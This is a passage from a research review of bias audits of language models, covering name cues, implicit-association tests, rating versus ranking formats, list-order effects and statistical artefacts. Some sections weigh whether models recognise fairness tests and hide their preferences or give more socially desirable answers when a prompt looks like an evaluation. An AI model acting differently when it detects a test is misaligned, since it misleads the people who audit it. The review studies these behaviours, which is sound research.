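$$k \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\tau}{g}\right)^2$$

Detecting a gap between groups as large as the usual difference between names in the same group takes about 16 names per group, and detecting a gap half that size takes about 63. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 for each combination of race and sex. Their three lists had few names in common but produced almost identical shifts, so 50 names seem to be enough to average out the effects of individual names, at least for that measure. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the lists share, such as a link with social class.

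Some groups are hard to signal with names, however many an audit uses. Many Black Americans have names that are just as common among White Americans, so an audit that uses only distinctive names leaves them out. Raters in the Claude 2 study failed to recognize most of the non-binary names. A name gives no sign of most disabilities and is only an uncertain sign of religion. For these groups, a researcher has to state the identity or include details such as membership of an association, and both methods have complications.

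### Why a stated label can get a guarded answer

A stated identity is the clearest cue, but it also reveals that the question touches on race or sex. Developers train models not to say offensive things about named groups, and people who rate answers can easily spot a stereotype when the prompt contains the word "Black". Hofmann and colleagues point out that common datasets for this training have no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of two dialects equally. A model can therefore learn to be careful when an identity is stated without changing how it responds to dialect.

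A model that is careful about a stated identity can still treat people unequally. Claude 2 favoured Black people more when the prompt stated their race than when it gave a name. In the personas that Lutz and colleagues collected, explicit labels produced more stereotyped wording than names did. The effect of a label depends on the task. Ethnicity is part of the task when a model is asked to describe "a Hispanic woman", but there is an obvious reason to ignore it when the model is asked whether to hire her.

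In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for bias that direct questions might miss. GPT-4 had done well on three standard tests. On BBQ, for instance, it correctly answered 98% of the time that there wasn't enough information. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words when, for example, Black faces share a key with pleasant or unpleasant words.

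Models got a list of words and had to write one of two names or groups after each. Suppose the names are Julia and Ben, and the list has seven words about weddings and seven about offices. If $J_w$ and $J_o$ are the numbers of wedding and office words that the model gives to Julia, and $B_w$ and $B_o$ are the numbers it gives to Ben, the score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{J_w}{J_w+J_o}+\frac{B_o}{B_w+B_o}-1$$

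If Julia gets six wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets one wedding word and five office words, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58. The maximum is 1, and an even split gives 0.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and early 2024 and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4, for example, put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. This result may partly reflect negative meanings of "black" that have nothing to do with people, as in "black mood" or "blacklist". The bias was much smaller with African names than with the word "black". The test also forces a choice, so it can't distinguish a model that has a stereotype from one that has learned about the stereotype and is predicting what the user wants.

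To see whether the scores predict behaviour, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete a word list and then make a related decision, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The odds of a stereotyped decision were 2.68 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, so it may have given Julia the wedding workshop only because it had already put her name next to "wedding" seven times. Bai and colleagues also designed the decisions to resemble the word lists, and they acknowledge that this may make the decisions less realistic.

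### Measuring the reasoning instead of the answer

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured how much text a model generates before answering, as a rough equivalent of a person's reaction time. They told models to sort names by a fixed rule. The stereotyped rule paired men's names with "career" and women's names with "family", and the other rule reversed the pairs. A model that follows instructions gives an acceptable answer under either rule, so any difference is in the reasoning before the answer.

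OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the sorting rule went against the usual association. Three other models, including DeepSeek-R1, showed the same tendency on most of the ten tests. In the test on flowers and insects, all five models used more tokens to sort flowers as unpleasant. The extra tokens therefore seem to reflect an unfamiliar pairing, which isn't the same as prejudice.

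Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually did the opposite on race and sex, using more tokens for the stereotyped rule. Its reasoning mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials 1,672 times, so it often recognised the kind of test it was taking. It refused 21% of the tasks, compared with 6% for o3-mini, and nearly all refusals across the models were in tests about race. Most of Claude's refusals came when the rule was to link Black people with unpleasant words, and most of o3-mini's came when the rule was to link White people with them. This looks like a difference in post-training, but either refusal is defensible because both rules are insulting to a racial group.

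Lee and Lai did not test whether models that use more tokens on unfamiliar pairings also treat people unequally. A model could use more tokens when responding to a female engineer and still give her the same salary advice it would give a man, or even better advice because of the extra tokens.

Word association scores have somewhat more evidence behind them. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks across ten models. They also found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the associations, whereas *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a reduction for some kinds of bias. Even if these scores do predict behaviour, they are most useful for deciding where to look for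 bias, which is also how Bai and colleagues recommend using them. A researcher can then test the model's real decisions directly.

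## When the form of the test decides the result

A model may appear to favour minorities when asked one question and disfavour them when asked another, even when the names and applications are the same. Comparing earlier audits can't isolate this effect, because they also differed in their models, names and tasks. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) therefore gave 14 models the same requests for charitable aid in several formats, and the direction of the bias changed with the format.

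### Rating requests one at a time or ranking them together

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide. Lukk then made a version of each appeal for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, suggested by the name, for a total of 600 requests. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked bundles of two to five requests, and divided $10,000 among the people in a bundle.

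| Claimants compared with White ones | Rated one at a time (points) | Ranked side by side (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No detectable difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044* |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

(The asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant.) These effects are small. A loss of 0.067 positions is equivalent to Asian claimants dropping one place in every fifteenth ranking. The reversal is also clear only for Asian claimants. Black claimants gained the most from ratings but had no detectable loss in rankings. One possible reason for the change is that moving one person up a ranking moves another down, whereas a generous rating doesn't affect anyone else.

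How the models divided the money depended on how obvious the comparison was. In "transparent" bundles, the requests were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In "disguised" bundles, the claimants also described different situations. Equal splits fell to 2% of the bundles that varied race, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that tests with identical requests understate the disparities the same models produce in more realistic conditions.

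Some of the $121 is probably noise, because it averages the size of each model's gap regardless of direction. Suppose the difference between two claimants' shares has a standard deviation of $1,000 across bundles (an invented figure). Over 120 bundles, a model with no racial preference would still show a gap of about $73 on average. Equal splits contain no such noise, so the two kinds of bundle would differ even for an unbiased model.

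The reason for a claimant's need mattered much more than the claimant's name. Claimants whose need came from a stigmatised cause, such as drinking, received about $795 more if they had started to address that cause.

### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, with the same 40 names as Lukk. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, gave it a yes or no, and ranked profiles in bundles of four, with ties allowed.

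The ranking bundles came in four kinds:

- *Matched, with different races.* One profile appears under four names, one for each race.
- *Matched, with a trivial difference.* One profile appears four times under names from the same group, and only a hobby or neighbourhood changes.
- *Disguised.* Both the names and the quality of the profiles differ, so no single bundle looks like a test of bias.
- *Placebo.* The quality differs as in a disguised bundle, but all four names suggest the same race and sex. Any "racial" difference here is a false alarm.

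A disguised bundle cannot show bias on its own, because the best candidate ought to win. The solution is to balance race, quality and position across several bundles, as in this example:

| Bundle | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, best | Black, good | Hispanic, fair | Asian, weak |
| 2 | Black, fair | White, weak | Asian, best | Hispanic, good |
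| 3 | Hispanic, weak | Asian, fair | White, good | Black, best |
| 4 | Asian, good | Hispanic, best | Black, weak | White, fair |

Each race appears once at every position and once at every level of quality. A model that ranks only by quality gives each race an average rank of 2.5, and so does a model that always prefers the first candidate. A consistent departure from 2.5 therefore suggests that the names are affecting the ranking.

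None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They covered three domains, three question formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). The main test was whether the gap between Black and White job candidates changed direction between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

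The stronger evidence comes from equivalence tests like those in the pain study, with Lukk's largest effects as the margins.

| Format | Domain | Published effect | Did the study rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | All three | 0.090 points | Yes |
| Ranking | Hiring | 0.067 positions | Yes, after 600 extra bundles |
| Ranking | Lending | 0.067 positions | No; it could reliably detect only 0.132 or more |
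| Ranking | Triage | 0.067 positions | No; it could reliably detect only 0.232 or more |

Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to add the extra hiring bundles after seeing the first results. A more serious limitation is that their hiring result compares Black and White candidates, whereas the 0.067 penalty comes from Lukk's Asian claimants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The study therefore rules out a hiring penalty of that size for Black candidates, but not for Asian candidates.

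Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their method could find a real bias by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 at 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate could be distinguished from zero. The method can therefore find a large bias, but this test doesn't show that it would find one as small as those Lukk reported.

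Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's own appeals on their five models. The estimates had the same signs as the originals, at +0.193 points for Black claimants' ratings and −0.064 positions for Asian claimants' rankings, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may depend on something about the charity appeals, or it may be too small for five models to show reliably. Another possibility is that Lukk's ranking instructions left no room for ties, which forced the models to reveal a preference. That explanation seems weak for disguised bundles, because Vohra and Ravikiran's models could have tied those but did not.

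### Why a tie between identical applications shows nothing

In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. They asked once as an open question and once with five answer choices, one of which was a test of fairness or bias.

| Bundle | Called a fairness test, open question | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Tied |
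|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, different races | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Matched, different hobby or neighbourhood | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguised | 2% | 70% | 0% |
| Placebo | 5% | 74% | 0% |

The models also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby (second row), where they had no racial preference to hide. This undermines the explanation that the ties in the first row came from models spotting the test and hiding their preferences. The instructions allowed equal ranks and the qualifications were identical, so a tie was the sensible answer. A model that would favour White applicants in a close contest could give the same tie as a model with no preference.

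Recognition of the test and identical content also always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether either one caused the ties. Separating them would require identical applications that models don't recognise as a test, or different applications that they do recognise as one.

The same problem affects Lukk's equal splits. Lukk argues that they are specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical requests gave different reasons for the need. But the reason for a need is relevant to a charity's decision. The hobby bundles are a better comparison because a hobby is irrelevant to an employer, and they suggest that models treat any trivial difference this way. Lukk also allows that equal shares may simply be the correct response to equal needs.

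Multiple-choice questions can overstate how often models recognize a fairness test. In the multiple-choice column, models called 74% of placebo bundles fairness tests, although those bundles contained no racial or gender contrast, so the list of answers must have suggested the idea. When asked the open question, no model called a single application a fairness test. Audits that show one application at a time may therefore avoid much of this problem, although *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), which Lukk cites, found more socially desirable answers about gender when a prompt resembled an evaluation.

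### Who comes first on the list

In the disguised bundles, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects is not statistically significant, so list order mattered about as much as race or sex, and possibly more.

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) found a larger order effect with two candidates. Twenty models chose between a man and a woman in 24 scenarios. Being chosen was good in half the scenarios, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and bad in the other half, such as a layoff or an eviction. The two people had different documents, and each pair of documents appeared twice, with the male and female labels swapped the second time. A model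 that always chose the stronger document would therefore choose the man once and the woman once for each pair.

| Outcome for the person chosen | Signs of sex in the prompt | Women chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Name and stated gender | 56.4% |
| Good | Name only | 54.1% |
| Bad | Name and stated gender | 48.7% |

The preference for women was significant in 10 of the 12 scenarios with a good outcome. The exceptions were both medical decisions, one about an organ transplant and one about triage. Ethnicity had a tiny effect, against White candidates, and it disappeared when names were the only sign of a candidate's ethnicity.

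The models chose the first-listed person in 57.2% of the decisions with a good outcome, so order had slightly more influence than the candidate's sex. If Rozado had always listed the man first, a model with this order preference and no gender preference would have appeared to favour men by 14 percentage points. The order effect was much weaker or absent when the outcome was bad.

Rozado swapped the labels but kept each document in its place, so the first document may sometimes have been better. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because if chance decided the order of 600 pairs, the better document would usually come first in about 46% to 54% of them.

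Rozado's results also show that side-by-side comparison doesn't always hurt disadvantaged groups. An earlier study by Rozado covered 22 models and 70 professions, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). The models favored résumés with women's names when comparing two candidates, but treated men and women more equally when assessing each résumé alone. In Lukk's experiment, by contrast, comparison turned a small advantage for Asian claimants into a penalty.

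Some models prefer candidates who appear later. The four open models that Roy and colleagues tested on résumés favoured the second of two candidates and the last of four. When the stronger of two résumés came first, two of the models chose it less than half the time, usually picking the weaker one because it came second.

Pauli and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders to cancel their grader's preference for the first text. The same two results can also measure that preference. If the first-listed candidate leads by $v_1$ when A comes first and by $v_2$ when B does, the preference for A is $q=(v_1-v_2)/2$ and the preference for whoever comes first is $b=(v_1+v_2)/2$. For example, if A leads by 3 points when listed first and B leads by 1 when listed first, then $q=1$ and $b=2$. The model slightly prefers A, but a test that always listed B first would show B winning. *The Format is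 the Filter* (2026) used this method on models that grade pairs of answers and found that, given identical inputs, DeepSeek and Qwen models preferred the second answer and a Nemotron model preferred the first.

Averaging over both orders can still hide the fact that a model isn't making a judgement. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, gave models two sentences about a social group and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B almost always answered yes, so it was right 100% of the time when the stereotypical sentence came first and 0.5% of the time when it came second. The average is close to 50%, which looks like perfect neutrality. On another test, swapping two answer options changed between 0% and 72.6% of answers, depending on the model and the kind of bias. The model whose answers never changed ignores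 the order of the options by design, so developers can avoid this problem.

### Two mistakes that looked like bias

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the instructions for some hiring profiles, and at first the new wording seemed to put Black candidates 0.32 points behind White ones. The gap appeared because Black names happened to be assigned to weaker applications in this part of the study. Those applications had averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the new wording shrank to −0.01. Random or rotating assignment of names is therefore not enough unless someone checks the result in every subset of the data.

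The second mistake came from comparing too many groups with too few repetitions. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how models act as agents instead of what they say about groups. Four models decided whether to advance a job applicant, approve a loan or escalate a patient's case, and also gave a score. Each profile appeared under names suggesting six groups, one for each combination of three races and two sexes. Some instructions asked the model to reason first, to stage a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether it wanted more information. The models made each decision in response to a single request, and no software carried it out, so the study tests decisions under different instructions more than it tests working agents.

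In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues took the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the six groups and divided it by the difference between two runs of the same prompt, a measure of the noise floor. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as substantial disparity. But six numbers spread out more than two do, even when they all come from the same source. Two rolls of a die differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six rolls differ by 4.1. For scores with normally distributed noise, the expected ratio without any bias is

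$$\frac{d_2(6)}{d_2(2)}=\frac{2.534}{1.128}\approx 2.25$$

where $d_2(k)$ is the average range of $k$ random draws, measured in standard deviations. Nearly all of the apparent disparity was therefore an artefact. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If every group has a 10% chance of a yes, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but at least one of six groups differs from the others 47% of the time.

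The remedy is to compare the six-group gap with the gap that noise alone would produce among six runs. Morla and colleagues applied this correction to 7,909 decisions. In the 23 combinations of model, domain and instruction with a stable noise estimate, the median ratio of the observed gap to the noise gap was 0.88, so the typical gap was no larger than noise alone would produce.

A small but consistent bias can be hard to see in such a gap. If one group always scores 2 points lower and noise moves each score by 5 points, another group will often have the lowest score on any one profile. Morla and colleagues shuffled the group labels within each profile thousands of times to see how often chance would produce average differences between groups as large as the real ones. Four of 34 combinations remained significant after correction. All four were in hiring, and in each one White men's names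 had the lowest average, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet advanced 50.0% of White men and 64.6% of Black women, which would fail the four-fifths rule. That result is a reason to test the model further, but with only 24 profiles it is weak evidence about real applicants. Asking for reasoning or a debate did not steadily widen the gaps.

### Small rating advantages and the weakness of names

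Vohra and Ravikiran's null result may hide a small, real preference, and they accept that their data fit this reading. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants' in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. Both intervals excluded zero before correction, and the hiring estimate was positive in four of the five models. Lukk and Gaebler and colleagues found advantages in the same direction, as did Morla and colleagues in hiring. Morla and colleagues' finding is not fully independent, because Vohra and Ravikiran took their profiles from *AgentFairBench*.

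The advantage seems too small to matter much in practice. An average of 0.047 points is equivalent to one applicant in 21 getting one extra point. When the same models gave a yes or no on the same job applications, they said yes to White candidates only 0.2 percentage points more often than to Black candidates, a difference that could be due to chance. In two models, turning reasoning on reduced the rating advantage from 0.075 to 0.009. These models are recent, and some earlier ones showed gaps in the opposite direction.

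A name may also be too weak a cue to trigger a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check whether their models recognised the race each name suggested, and in Tonneau and colleagues' study, models often missed it when they saw only a first name. Full names work better. When Morla and colleagues asked four models directly, all four identified the intended race of every name, but two also took most of the Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad, which confuses race with immigration.

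Extra cues help models identify candidates from some groups. When Keita and colleagues added affiliations and languages to their résumés, models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates at least 98.5% of the time. They identified White candidates only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Repeating the disguised rankings with memberships or dialect would show whether the null result depends on names.

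### Why one test can't pick the fairer model

If the format affects the result, a buyer can't safely use one test to choose between models. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten recent models in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*. Eight tests detected bias, but they ranked the models differently. Agreement among the eight rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), while random rankings would average 0.12.

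The direction of the bias also depended on the format of the test. When models had to choose between equally qualified job candidates, they usually favoured women, and in a similar test of social class, 273 of 278 decisions favoured the working-class candidate. When models wrote freely or interpreted pronouns, they followed the usual gender stereotypes. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that changing between closed, scaled and open answers could completely reverse the ranking of three small models.

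Guey and colleagues believe that the tests measure different things, but their evidence is only suggestive. Each test had just 12 to 40 items, and most could not give a stable ranking of the models. The researchers added six weaker models, whose differences should have been easier to detect, and the tests still disagreed. But they did not run their two most reliable tests on those models. Longer versions of the tests would show whether they still disagree once each gives a stable ranking.
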